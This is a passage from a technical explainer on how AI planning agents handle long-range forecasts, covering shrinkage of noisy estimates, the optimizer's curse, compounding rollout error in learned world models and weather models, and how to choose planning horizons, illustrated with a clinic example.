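The formula for the weight requires normal distributions, but the rule that noisier estimates should be shrunk more holds more widely. Vaeth (2025), in *Imprecision Attenuates Updating*, proves it for noise that is symmetric with a single peak and any prior that is symmetric and log-concave, meaning the logarithm of its density never curves upwards. The normal distribution is one such prior, as are several others whose tails fall off quickly.

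In Vaeth's theorem, one kind of noise is less precise than another only if the ratio of its density to the other's never falls as errors get larger, so larger errors tend to be more likely under the less precise noise, relative to the other. Under these conditions, the less precise projection always gives a best estimate at least as close to the prior mean, whatever the projection is. Conversely, if two kinds of noise are not related in this way, the rule fails for some log-concave prior and some projection. A larger variance alone is therefore not enough, but for most common distributions, scaling up every error by the same factor is enough.

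The best estimate can even be more extreme than the projection. Chambers and Healy, in *Updating Toward the Signal*, show that it always lies between the prior mean and the projection if the prior and the noise are both symmetric with a single peak. If the prior lacks either property, there is some symmetric, single-peaked noise for which the best estimate can fall outside that range. Suppose a reform will either gain 10 units or lose 10, with equal probability, and the agent projects a gain of 2 with a typical error of 5. If the noise is normal, this projection is about five times as likely when the reform works as when it backfires. The chance that the reform works is therefore 83%, and the best estimate is a gain of 6.6 units, more than three times the projection.

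Heavy tails, which make extreme values much more common than in a normal distribution, cause a different problem. When a projection is far from what the agent would expect from its prior, normal distributions always produce a compromise between the two. With heavy tails, the agent may instead have to reject one of them almost completely, as O'Hagan and Pericchi explain in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, a review of the proofs. Which one it should reject depends on where the heavy tails are.

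The table compares two agents that receive the same projections. The first believes that programmes' effects have a standard deviation of 10 units, but that one projection in ten comes from a process prone to blunders. It assumes that projection errors have a standard deviation of 50 units for that process and 5 for the rest. The second believes that projection errors always have a standard deviation of 10 units, but that one programme in ten comes from a group with far larger effects, good or bad. It assumes that effects have a standard deviation of 50 units in that group and 5 in the rest.

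| Projection | Best estimate if blunders are common | Best estimate if huge effects are common |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9.2 | 2.8 |
| 60 | 2.3 | 57.7 |

The first agent estimates a smaller effect after seeing a projection of 60 than after seeing one of 12, because it concludes that 60 must be a mistake. The second agent concludes from the 60 that it has found one of the rare programmes with huge effects. Both reason correctly from their beliefs. When an agent receives a very large projection for the distant future, it needs to know whether errors of that size are more common than effects of that size. A weight based only on variances doesn't include that information.

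### The optimizer's curse

Shrinkage also corrects the overestimation that comes from choosing the option with the highest projection. Suppose the clinic compares two training programmes, each of which has an even chance of yielding 8 or 12 units a year. Each projection is equally likely to be 2 units too high or 2 too low, so it can be 6, 10 or 14. The agent picks the programme with the higher projection, or either one if they tie. On average, the chosen programme is projected to yield 11.5 units a year but yields only 10.75.

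With more noise, the agent expects more from its choice but gets less. If each projection is off by either 2 or 6 units, in either direction, the winning projection averages 12.75 units and the winning programme yields about 10.4.

To correct the projections, the agent can replace each with the average true value of the programmes that would produce it. In the first version of the example, a projection of 14 becomes 12 because only a 12-unit programme can produce it, and a projection of 6 becomes 8 because only an 8-unit programme can. A projection of 10 stays at 10 because it is equally likely to come from either. The winner's corrected estimate then averages 10.75, which is also the winning programme's average yield. This works because the corrected estimates are right on average for every possible set of projections, so they stay right on average when the agent chooses the highest.

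The curse is weaker when the options really differ. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives the figures below for three options with equally noisy estimates. These figures replace those in the original paper, which were too low because of a simulation error. The first two columns are in standard deviations of the noise.

| Gap between neighbouring true values | Average overestimate of the chosen option | Chance of choosing the best |
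|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

Long-range projections would usually be in the upper rows, because more noise makes any given difference between options smaller by comparison.

#### Comparing near and distant projects

The correction matters most when some projections are much noisier than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a choice among 30 charities whose true effects had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. Half were "grounded", with estimates typically off by 50 lives, and half were "speculative", with estimates typically off by 200.

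When the simulated donor chose the charity with the highest raw estimate, it picked a speculative one 93% of the time, usually wrongly. Ignoring the speculative charities would have saved nearly twice as many lives. The shrinkage formula gives weights of 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 for the grounded charities and 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 for the speculative ones, so a speculative charity needs an estimate four times as high to tie with a grounded one. With these weights, the donor chose a grounded charity about 90% of the time, made the right choice between the two types about 75% of the time, and saved more lives on average than under any of the other rules.

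The speculative charities were no worse on average than the grounded ones. If their true effects had also varied four times as widely, both groups would have had a weight of 0.8. An agent would therefore be wrong to penalise every distant project for being uncertain if distant projects also had a wider range of true effects, because a growing prior variance can cancel the effect of growing noise.

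titotal's simulation worked so well because the donor knew both spreads exactly, which no real donor does. One way to estimate them is hierarchical Bayesian analysis, a method that Gelman recalls using in *The optimizer’s curse*. It treats the options as members of a group and learns about the group's true spread from all the estimates together. In a simple version, if 30 candidate programmes have projections with a standard deviation of 10 units and the errors have a standard deviation of 8, the true effects have a variance of about 100 − 64 = 36, and each projection should get a weight of 0.36. Errors that the projections share need separate treatment. If all 30 assume the same future drug price, a mistake about the price may make all of them too high without changing which one comes first, so the curse is weaker than the formula suggests.

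### Avoiding a second discount

An agent that has shrunk its estimates should not discount them again for the same uncertainty. If a is 0.1, the clinic's training programme is worth 128 units after shrinkage. If an analyst multiplied each shrunk figure by 1/(1 + 0.1t) again because it was a long-range forecast, the total would fall to about 75, and the clinic would mistakenly fund the treatment instead.

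This can easily happen when different people or programs handle different stages. GiveWell, for example, multiplies the estimated benefits of deworming by 0.13 because the estimates depend heavily on follow-ups of a single experiment. titotal thinks it would be a mistake to add a further correction for the optimizer's curse, since the factor already allows for the possibility that the experiment got lucky. But titotal doubts that adjusting each charity separately fully accounts for GiveWell's own selection of the best ones.

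Some estimates need no shrinking. A contributor to the discussion of *how much do you believe your results* gives the example of an estimate that measures some of an act's effects exactly and uses the prior for the rest. This estimate may be far from the truth, but it is already the best guess. A forecaster asked for a best guess may also have already adjusted for noise, whereas the output of a spreadsheet or a rollout includes no such adjustment.

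To check which kind of estimate it has, the clinic can plot past results against its projections for each forecast horizon and fit a straight line. If projections 10 units above the average were followed by results only 4 units above the average, the slope is 0.4, and new projections of that kind should get a weight of 0.4. A slope of 1 means the projections are already properly shrunk. Under the assumptions of the original derivation, the slope equals 1/(1 + N(t)/P), so the clinic can measure the weight without estimating the noise and the prior separately. This works only for horizons at which the clinic already knows the results.

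## How errors grow inside a learned world model

An agent that plans with a world model makes long-range forecasts by chaining short ones. The clinic's agent might have a model that predicts next month's staff, patients and supplies from this month's, and run it 60 times to look five years ahead. The small monthly errors may grow until the forecast is useless or stay small however long the model runs, depending on the system being modeled as well as the model's quality.

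### How fast the error can grow

*Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (Asadi, Kim and colleagues, 2019) attributes error in a rollout to the model's imperfections and to its use, after the first step, of its own mistaken predictions as input.

The predicted state that the model takes as its next input may even be impossible. If the clinic's model predicts that the vaccine store will hold −20 doses in March, it has to predict April from a state that appears nowhere in its training data, and its April forecast could be far off.

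A simple formula limits how large the error can get. Let e be the most that the model can be wrong in one step from a correct state. Let K be its sensitivity, which means that two starting states one unit apart lead to predictions at most K units apart. Each step multiplies the existing error by up to K and adds up to e. After n steps from a correct start, the error is therefore at most

e + Ke + K²e + … + K^(n−1)e = e(K^n − 1)/(K − 1)

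When K is 1, the limit is n × e. If the starting state was wrong by d, the limit rises by K^n × d. The table shows the limit when e is 0.01.

| Steps | K = 0.9 | K = 1 | K = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 11.6 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1,378 |

With K at 0.9, the error never exceeds 0.1. A clinic that tops up its vaccine store to 500 doses every month is an extreme case of K below 1, because a mistake about today's stock disappears at the next delivery. If each case in an outbreak leads to 1.1 new cases a week, K is 1.1, and a forecast that misses 10 cases today will miss about 26 after ten weeks.

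Each step of a rollout adds an error of up to e and multiplies the existing error by up to K. Reducing e helps much less when K is high. Suppose a rollout becomes useless once its error could exceed 1. Halving e from 0.01 to 0.005 extends the usable rollout from 100 steps to 200 if K is 1, but only from 25 to 31 if K is 1.1. Designers can't simply choose a low K, because a model that captures everything about a system must be about as sensitive as the system.

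Errors that would shrink on their own can also grow when they feed each other. Suppose the errors in the clinic's predicted staff numbers and predicted patient numbers would each shrink by 10% a month. If each also adds 20% of its size to the other, because overworked staff leave and patients go elsewhere when staff are missing, their combined size grows by 10% a month. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) proves a general version of this for models of networks, where errors about the parts and errors about the links between them feed each other.

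### What this does to the value of a plan

The value of a plan is a total over the whole rollout, so it collects the errors from every step. Suppose K is 1, and each unit of error in the predicted state changes that step's benefit by at most one unit. The benefits can then be wrong by 0, e, 2e and so on, and over T steps the total can be wrong by

e × T(T − 1)/2

Asadi and colleagues prove an upper bound on prediction error that grows roughly with the square of the planning horizon. The bound for a 50-step plan is about 27 times the bound for a 10-step plan.

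Many planning algorithms multiply the benefit at step t by γ^t, where γ is a little below 1, instead of stopping at a fixed step. Their effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 steps when γ is 0.9 and 100 steps when γ is 0.99. The bound becomes eγ/(1 − γ)², which is 90e for the 10-step horizon and 9,900e for the 100-step horizon, so it still grows with roughly the square of the horizon.

When K is above 1, the bound grows faster than the square and stays finite only if γ × K is below 1. If K is 1.1, γ must be below 0.909, which means an effective horizon of less than 11 steps.

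The difference between two plans may still be more accurate than either total, because errors that the plans share partly cancel.

### Why planning favours the model's mistakes

These bounds treat errors as independent of the plan the agent picks. But the optimizer's curse applies to planning too. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically, and a planner may compare thousands of plans rather than thirty.

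Suppose the clinic's model was trained on data from years when the clinic always had four to eight nurses. It might extrapolate that a plan with one nurse would lower costs and barely change patient numbers. If the agent compares 1,000 staffing plans, and the model is accurate about 990 but greatly overestimates how well the other ten would work, the agent will probably choose one of those ten.

The worst errors are likely to involve untried actions. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) trained a group of models on records of only one of two options. The models disagreed about ten times as much about the untried option as about the recorded one. Avoiding everything unfamiliar also has a drawback, because a heavy penalty for uncertainty made the agent stay with the recorded option even when the other gave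 a higher reward.

A model's average accuracy on past records is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on the plan the agent selects. The clinic should check the selected plans separately, for example by trying one for a month and comparing the results with the model's predictions.

### Real errors can be much smaller than the bound

Song and Cai measured rollout errors in simulated networks of 50 connected parts, arranged in seven layouts. The table gives the median squared error for four of their six models.

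| Model | 1 step | 8 steps | 48 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph convolution | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| No network structure | 0.13 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| Message passing | 0.0018 | 0.0002 | 0.0003 |
| "Error-Aware" | 0.0017 | 0.0002 | 0.0003 |

Rollout error was lower after 48 steps than after one for five of the six models Song and Cai tested. It increased with the horizon for the graph convolution model, although they conclude that it does so in general. When the researchers disturbed a rollout in which the links stayed fixed, the effect quickly died away. These simulated systems apparently settle down by themselves, so early mistakes stop mattering.

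The worst-case formula would have predicted errors poorly here. Song and Cai estimated an amplification factor, which plays the role of K, for each layout. The averages ranged from about 9 to 225, which would allow very rapid growth, yet the layout with the highest factor had the smallest median error after 32 steps. The factor predicted how quickly errors grew somewhat better than how large they became.

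The models did much worse when the network changed. After 32 steps, models trained on fixed links had about 11 times the error of models trained on changing links. The clinic's model could fail this way if it learned how patients move between clinics before a new road changed where they go.

An agent should therefore measure how its errors grow instead of calculating the worst case. It can start rollouts from many past states, compare each predicted step with what actually happened, and plot the average error against the number of steps. The clinic's monthly records would be enough for this, at least over the first year or two.

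### How far ahead learned weather models can see

Weather forecasters can compare their forecasts with the actual weather thousands of times. AI weather models learn from about 40 years of records to predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours or a day ahead. To forecast further ahead, they use their own predictions as input. A common score is the correlation between the predicted and actual departures from normal weather for the date. Forecasters usually consider a forecast useful until this score falls below 0.6.

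The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began issuing forecasts from a learned model in 2025. Its *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that for most variables this model's errors are 5 to 15% lower than those of its physics-based model, out to 15 days. The advantage may not hold at particular places. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) compared forecasts at weather stations and found that the physics-based ones were more accurate at every range before statistical correction. This might be because ECMWF's learned model uses a coarser grid.

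Forecasting the weather in the third and fourth weeks ahead remains very difficult. In *Evaluation of medium range machine learning models for sub-seasonal prediction* (2026), a physics-based system beat two AI models at that range, probably in part because it simulated the ocean, which changes slowly. Its forecast was also an average of several runs, which usually improves accuracy.

#### Why longer steps gave better forecasts

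The size of a model's time step greatly affects how far ahead it can forecast. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, ran four versions of the AI model Pangu-Weather, which take steps of 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. The version with 24-hour steps had useful skill for 9.3 days, compared with 2.0 days for the version with one-hour steps.

The one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps to cover a day, but Hassanzadeh and colleagues think its errors also grow faster for another reason. Forecast errors grow fastest in small, short-lived features such as individual storms, then spread to larger ones. A model that steps forward a day at a time learns the average influence of these features without having to track them, so it avoids their rapid error growth.

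They tested this explanation on a simple mathematical system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. One model learned from every variable at the finest time step, and it behaved most like the real system. A second model learned from only the slow variables, at steps ten times as long. But the first model's forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times less accurate than the second's. Errors in those variables grew about eight times more slowly in the second model.

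This stability can make an agent overconfident. A common way to estimate uncertainty is to run a model from several slightly different starting states and see how far the results spread. In the real atmosphere, tiny differences grow very quickly at first (the butterfly effect). Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that most AI weather models do not reproduce this, and *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) found the same weakness in four recent models. Runs of these models may therefore stay too close together and understate the uncertainty.

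Adamov, Fuhrer and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastically Perturbed Weights*, increased the spread among forecasts by making small random changes to the weights of existing weather models. Their ten-day forecasts scored 0.04 to 0.13 lower than those of the best AI model built to estimate uncertainty, on a scale where 0 matches a forecast based on past weather for the date and 1 is perfect. The method needs no retraining, but the researchers had to find the best place to make the changes separately for each model.

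#### Testing the two-week limit

Meteorologists have long believed that detailed weather forecasts can't reach much beyond two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged this with GraphCast, another AI weather model. For forecasts from 2020, they used the weather that actually occurred to search for the starting states that would have given GraphCast its best predictions. Their changes to the starting states were about as large as the usual errors in estimates of the atmosphere's current state.

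| Forecast | Days of useful skill |
|---|---|
| Pangu-Weather, one-hour steps | 2.0 |
| Pangu-Weather, 24-hour steps | 9.3 |
| GraphCast, starting states chosen with hindsight | 27.5 |

When Vonich and Hakim put the improved starting states into Pangu-Weather, its error at day four fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Better starting states alone should have helped both models about as much, so much of GraphCast's improvement probably came from adjustments that cancelled its own mistakes. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the improved data, however, which makes the comparison slightly unfair to their method.

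The experiment shows that GraphCast can follow the real weather for about four weeks from some starting state, but nobody knows how to find that state in advance. Ordinary improvements in measurement would help much less. When Vonich and Hakim ran GraphCast from pairs of almost identical states, the differences between the forecasts eventually doubled about once a day. At that rate, cutting the starting error to a tenth would extend the forecast by only about 3.3 days.

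### Language models as simulators

An agent can also use a language model as its world model. It would describe the clinic and a proposed action, ask the model what the clinic will look like next month, and then ask about the month after. Zidan, Pan and colleagues argue in *World Models* (2026) that language models generally keep no lasting record of the world's state and struggle with long-range planning. This is a general judgement, not a measurement, and their examples, GPT-4 and o1, are now old.

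The long-task tests described earlier measured one ability a simulator needs, keeping track of a changing state without letting old mistakes cause new ones. GPT-5 did well at this on a simple task. But those tests gave the models exact rules for updating the state, and nobody can give the clinic's agent an exact rule for how nurses respond to late pay.

Dividing the work between a language model and ordinary software could avoid some mistakes, as it did when models passed the exact calculations in puzzles to a program. The software could track the clinic's stock, payroll and appointments, while the model predicts how people will behave. The software would also rule out impossible states, such as a negative number of vaccine doses.

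A language model can also skip the rollout and predict the outcome directly from the plan. GPT-6 Astra did this when it predicted the results of economics studies without simulating the months in between. A direct forecast can't accumulate errors from step to step, but it gives the agent no intermediate predictions to check. The clinic could compare both kinds of forecast on past decisions to see which was more accurate at each horizon.

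### Slowing the growth of errors

Designers of other world models can also avoid feeding predictions back into the model. Asadi and colleagues trained one function to predict the state after one step, another to predict it after two, and so on up to T steps. Each function starts from the real present state and a list of actions. In their analysis, the main part of the error in a plan's value then grows with T − 1 instead of T(T − 1)/2, or 49 instead of 1,225 for 50 steps. A smaller part still grows with the square of T, because longer lists of actions are harder to learn from.

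On three simple control tasks, with forecasts up to eight steps ahead, this multi-step model did at least as well as a one-step model. Training it takes T times as much computation, although the total running time was always less than double. The model also needs varied data. If the clinic can choose among five actions each month, there are almost 10 million possible sequences over ten months, and its records contain very few of them.

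A related method predicts the whole sequence of future states at once. In *Diffusion World Model* (2024), agents trained with such a model still performed well when it predicted 31 steps ahead. The versions that predicted one state at a time already suffered from compounding errors over runs of only one to five steps.

Layer normalisation is a simpler change. It rescales the model's internal signals to a fixed overall size at every step, which limits how far the predicted state can move per step. If that limit is c, the prediction can move at most n × c from its starting point in n steps, so it can't grow exponentially. When Ni and colleagues simulated a running robot, predictions from a model without layer normalisation diverged after about ten steps, while those from a model with it stayed bounded.

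Bounded predictions can still be wrong, and the bounds depend on what the model learned in training. A clinic's model trained on ordinary months might therefore be unable to predict a sudden collapse in staffing.

Longer time steps, which worked well for Pangu-Weather, leave out detail. A model of the clinic with monthly steps might forecast next year's staff numbers better than one with daily steps, but it couldn't show that nobody will be on duty next Sunday. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also ask whether the missing detail is one reason AI weather models struggle with unprecedented extremes. ECMWF's learned model, for example, predicts the paths of tropical cyclones better than its physics-based model but tends to underestimate their intensity. An agent that needs both detail and range could use a daily model for the next few weeks and a monthly one after that.

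The remaining method is to re-anchor the rollout, which means restarting it from new observations. ECMWF's learned model begins each 15-day forecast from a fresh estimate of the atmosphere, according to workshop slides by Magnusson. A physics-based system produces that estimate, so the learned model does not entirely replace the older system.

Re-anchoring can greatly reduce errors when K is above 1. With e at 0.01 and K at 1.1, the error could reach 11.6 over 50 steps, but if the agent observes the true state every ten steps, it never exceeds 0.16. Observations contain errors too, and the model magnifies them. If each observation is off by 0.05, the error could grow to about 0.29 over the next ten steps.

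Collecting these observations would take work, such as counting the clinic's stock and surveying its staff. They correct the model's estimate of the current state but not its rules for how that state changes, so if nurses start leaving for a new reason, the clinic also has to retrain the model. Re-anchoring helps only with decisions the agent can still change. If the clinic signs a five-year training contract today, it has to rely on a five-year rollout that starts today, however often it checks the results afterwards.

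## Choosing how far ahead a planner should look

A planner that relies on a learned model can often make better decisions by looking less far ahead than its goals extend, even with unlimited computation. Looking further takes in more consequences but also lets the model's errors affect the plan more. The best distance depends on how much data the model learned from and on how the planner estimates the value of what happens after its simulation ends. If that estimate is poor, a short simulation can do much worse than a long one.

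### Why a shorter horizon can give a better plan

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) separates the evaluation horizon, over which results count, from the planning horizon, which a designer can choose. A clinic might care about the next 100 months but let its agent plan as if only the next 25 mattered. In the paper's analysis, the agent estimates a model from data, finds the plan (a rule for what to do in every state) that is best in that model, and follows it in the real world.

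They prove a limit on how much worse this plan can be than the best possible one. Their formula uses discount factors, but it is easier to read with effective horizons, 1/(1 − γ). If D is the evaluation horizon, H is the planning horizon and no step can yield more than one unit of benefit, then

loss ≤ (D − H) + 2H² × √(ln(2SAN/δ) / 2n)

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and n is how many times the agent has observed each action in each state. N is the number of plans that could be best at that planning horizon, depending on how actions lead from state to state. The limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

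D − H is the loss from short-sightedness. The rest is the loss from overfitting, which means choosing a plan that suits the model's mistakes. The table shows the limit when D is 100 and the square root is 0.01, except in the last column, where four times as much data halves the square root.

| Planning horizon | Short-sightedness | Overfitting | Total | Total with four times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
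| 10 | 90 | 2 | 92 | 91 |
| 25 | 75 | 12.5 | 87.5 | 81.3 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 75 |
| 100 | 0 | 200 | 200 | 100 |

The best horizon is 25 steps with the original data and 50 with the larger set.

Overfitting grows with the horizon because the planner has more candidate plans to choose from, much as in the optimizer's curse. If only this month's benefits count, the only candidate is to take the most beneficial action in each state, whatever the model predicts for next month. At long horizons, many plans could be best under some set of predictions, so a mistaken prediction can make a bad plan look good. With ten states and two actions, there are 1,024 possible plans, and Jiang and colleagues prove that at least 256 of them could be best if the horizon is long enough.

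They tested the idea on 1,000 randomly generated problems of this size, with an evaluation horizon of 100 steps. They gave the planner between 5 and 50 short records of random behaviour and tried 11 discount factors. On a typical problem, the loss was lowest at an intermediate horizon and rose on either side. The best horizon lengthened with more data on nearly every problem. But even with 50 records, the best discount factor averaged no more than 0.65, which is an effective horizon of about three steps.

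Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* and found the same U-shaped curves. They also showed that the formula is far too pessimistic for setting a horizon. On these problems, its lowest point does not reach the full horizon until the agent has observed every action in every state more than 900,000 times. The first table has the same weakness, because a limit of 200 units is useless when no plan could lose more than 100. The formula explains the trade-off, but a designer has to find the best horizon by testing.

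Even with a perfect model, a planner can make worse decisions by looking further ahead if it can examine only a sample of possible futures. Jiang and colleagues gave a planner an accurate simulator and let it sample 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 futures before each decision. An intermediate depth worked best at each sample size, and the best depth increased with the number of samples.

Shortening the horizon is only one way to limit overfitting. Arumugam and colleagues had the planner assume it would sometimes take a random action by accident. This rules out plans that work only if everything goes as predicted, such as a clinic rota that collapses when one nurse is ill. The results closely resembled those for shortening the horizon, in that a moderate amount of randomness worked best and less was needed as data increased.

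### When an agent can afford to look further

Data from similar problems can lengthen the best horizon. Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022), in *POMRL*, combine the observations from a new task with the average from earlier tasks. The weight on the earlier average is

1 / (1 + σ²m(1 + 1/t))

where m is the number of observations of each action in each state, t is the number of tasks, and σ is the most that any transition probability differs from its average across tasks. Suppose the clinic's agent can learn from 40 clinics whose probabilities differ from the average by at most 10 percentage points. With 20 observations of its own, it should put a weight of 83% on the other clinics' average. With 500, it should put 16%. This is shrinkage again, applied to the model instead of to the final estimate. On a ten-state problem, giving more weight to a correct average reduced the loss and made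 longer horizons worthwhile.

How far ahead to plan also depends on how much actions change what happens next. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) uses this to derive a limit on how much an agent loses by planning less far ahead. If today's action has no effect on later states, the agent loses nothing by planning only one step ahead. The clinic can choose this month's health posters that way, but not its training programme. The results also suggest that short horizons may help more when the agent can see only part of the state, as when a clinic doesn't know which nurses are looking for other jobs.

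### Starting short rollouts from real situations

An agent can learn about many situations without simulating any of them for long. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that starts short simulations from states in the agent's real records and uses the simulated experience to improve its policy. If the clinic has six years of monthly records, its agent can simulate three months from each of 72 starting points, which gives 216 simulated months, each within three months of a real one.

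In 2019 this simple method needed less real data than earlier methods with learned models, and it eventually performed as well as the best methods without a learned model. It also worked on long tasks where other model-based methods had failed completely.

The method assumes that the records contain situations like those the new policy will create. Longer rollouts can take the simulated data further from the real data (*Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, 2024). That may be useful, because the agent needs to learn where its new policy leads, but the model's predictions in those situations are based on less evidence.

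### Valuing what happens after the rollout

A short rollout leaves out later benefits, so many planners add a learned estimate of how good the final state is. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual formula. With a rollout of H steps,

value = r(0) + γr(1) + … + γ^(H−1) r(H−1) + γ^H V(s(H))

where r(t) is the benefit at step t, s(H) is the state at the end, and V is the learned estimate of everything that follows. When H is zero, the agent does not use the model at all.

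V can change the clinic's choice between treatment and training. If the agent simulates five years of benefits from training, it counts 5 × 12 = 60 units and chooses treatment, which is worth 100. If V includes the other 180 units that trained workers will provide over the following 15 years, the agent chooses training. But if V is based on records from clinics where nobody had this training, its estimate for the final state may be no higher than for any other state, and the agent will choose treatment again.

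Leaving V out is the same as setting it to zero. The planner then gains nothing by saving resources for later, so it might plan to use up the clinic's whole vaccine stock in the last simulated month. Including V fixes this, but V is itself a long-range forecast, a single number summarizing what happens after the rollout ends, so it needs its own test even if the rollout is accurate.

### Looking further in some states than in others

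A model may be reliable in one situation and useless in another, so an agent that always uses the same rollout length will ignore good predictions or rely on bad ones. Xiao and colleagues train a second predictor to estimate how much model error will accumulate from each state. The agent averages the values from rollouts of different lengths, giving less weight to lengths with more expected error.

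Each rollout length's weight is proportional to e^(−error/τ), where τ controls how sharply the weights fall as the expected error grows. If τ is 1 and the expected errors are 0 with no rollout, 1 after five steps and 3 after ten, the weights are about 71%, 26% and 3.5%. The test used a maze of four rooms and a model that was perfect in three of them and completely wrong in the fourth. Learning failed with a fixed rollout length, and varying the length worked better than both fixing it and using a method without a model.

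This approach needs enough real experience to measure where the model goes wrong. The designer must also choose τ, because the theory doesn't show how much model error is too much.

In *Imagine-then-Plan* (2026), the agent uses its instructions and the current state to decide how many steps to imagine, from zero up to a fixed maximum. It is supposed to look further ahead before critical decisions than before trivial ones. It must therefore recognise a critical decision before simulating the results, which is hard when the danger is many steps away.

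#### Stopping when models disagree

An agent can also train several models on the same records and end a rollout when their predictions differ by more than a set amount. The predictions tend to differ more where there is less data. In one of Ni and colleagues' tests with a simulated running robot, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the accumulated error, so it was a good guide to which predictions were worse but not a direct measure of how wrong they were.

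Models can all make the same wrong prediction. If they were all trained on records from the years before a new road opened, they may all predict the old pattern of patient numbers. Training more models on the same records would not correct this.

Some planners generate several possible futures from one model and measure the spread among them. The robot planner in *Intercepting the Future* (2026) ends a rollout after ten steps at most, or earlier if this spread exceeds the 90th percentile of its values in the training data. A wide spread may mean that the model lacks data or that the outcome is random. The number of emergencies at the clinic varies a lot from day to day, yet the agent may know the average well enough to plan staffing. Stopping the rollout because of that variation would discard a useful forecast.

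Disagreement between predictors can also determine how long rollouts run while a model is training. In *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026) trained models of a four-legged robot to predict many steps ahead, and cut each training rollout short when five predictors disagreed too much.

| Training rollouts | Error over 32 steps | Error over 160 steps | Computation (rollout steps) |
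|---|---|---|---|
| Always 32 steps | 0.314 | 0.429 | 3,250 |
| Always 8 steps | 0.274 | 0.458 | 1,090 |
| Until the predictors disagreed | 0.288 | 0.389 | 924 |

The model trained on eight-step rollouts was the most accurate over 32 steps and the least accurate over 160. A designer who tested only the shorter range would have picked the wrong model for a long plan. The variable-length version used 72% less computation than the 32-step version. Its threshold came from the disagreement two steps ahead early in training, and looser thresholds did not improve accuracy.

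### Replanning after every step

An agent can take only the first action of its plan, observe the result and plan again, a method engineers call model predictive control. Each new forecast then starts from what the agent has just observed, which helps as long as the agent can still change its later actions.

A long planning horizon can do harm even when an agent replans at every step, because the later part of the rollout still influences the first action. *HaM-World* (2026) varied the horizon of a planner that replanned at every step on four simulated control tasks. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, scores on three of the four tasks were 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the system's usual six steps, and planning took at least three times as long. Some of the loss may have come from the search rather than the model, since the planner examined the same number of plans at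 every horizon and there are many more possible long plans than short ones.

How often to replan is a separate choice from how far ahead to look. Many robot controllers produce a fixed sequence of actions and carry out a set number of them before replanning. *Continue or Replan?* (2026) describes a small add-on that learns how many actions to carry out each time. Replanning the clinic's staff rotas every day could cause disruption that outweighs the benefit of better information.

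### When short rollouts fail

Long rollouts were essential to NEUBAY, an algorithm that Ni and colleagues built to control simulated robots. It learns from fixed records and cannot try out actions during training. Its rollouts often last 64 to 512 steps, although each step covers only a fraction of a second of movement.

NEUBAY trains 100 models on the records. Each rollout starts from a real starting point and uses one of the models. It continues until the task ends or the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the records. NEUBAY has no fixed limit on rollout length and no penalty for uncertainty. Ni and colleagues tested stricter limits on how much the predictions could differ, which shortened the rollouts. The table gives average scores (higher is better).

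| Disagreement at which rollouts stop | Movement, D4RL data | Movement, NeoRL data | Handling objects | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest in the records | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| 99.9th percentile | 69.6 | 58.8 | 17.8 | 35.8 |
| 99th percentile | 45.1 | 36.3 | 16.0 | 38.4 |
| 90th percentile | 22.5 | 16.7 | 1.9 | 32.7 |

At the 90th percentile, performance collapsed to nearly zero on 16 datasets. The agent expected far more reward than it received.

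Ni and colleagues trace this to V, the estimate of all rewards after the rollout. V's weight is γ^H, which for a γ of 0.99 is 95% after five steps, 53% after 64 and less than 1% after 512. With short rollouts, the agent therefore depends almost entirely on V, which can be much less accurate than the model.

V tends to be too high because the agent picks the action with the highest estimated value, which may be one that the records don't include. The agent can't test that action and discover the mistake. It then uses the inflated value to train V, so the error compounds. If the simulated rewards are accurate but each choice adds one unit of overestimation to V, the total overestimation settles at γ^H/(1 − γ^H) units, which is 99 with one-step rollouts, 19 with five steps, about 1 with 64 and almost nothing with 512.

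This is consistent with Jiang and colleagues' results because the two studies shorten different things. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, a shorter horizon gives later benefits less weight. A shorter rollout in NEUBAY leaves that weight unchanged but replaces more of the simulation with V. Ni and colleagues suggest lowering the discount factor when estimated values look too high. A designer can therefore simulate far ahead and still give distant benefits less weight.

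#### How strong the case for long rollouts is

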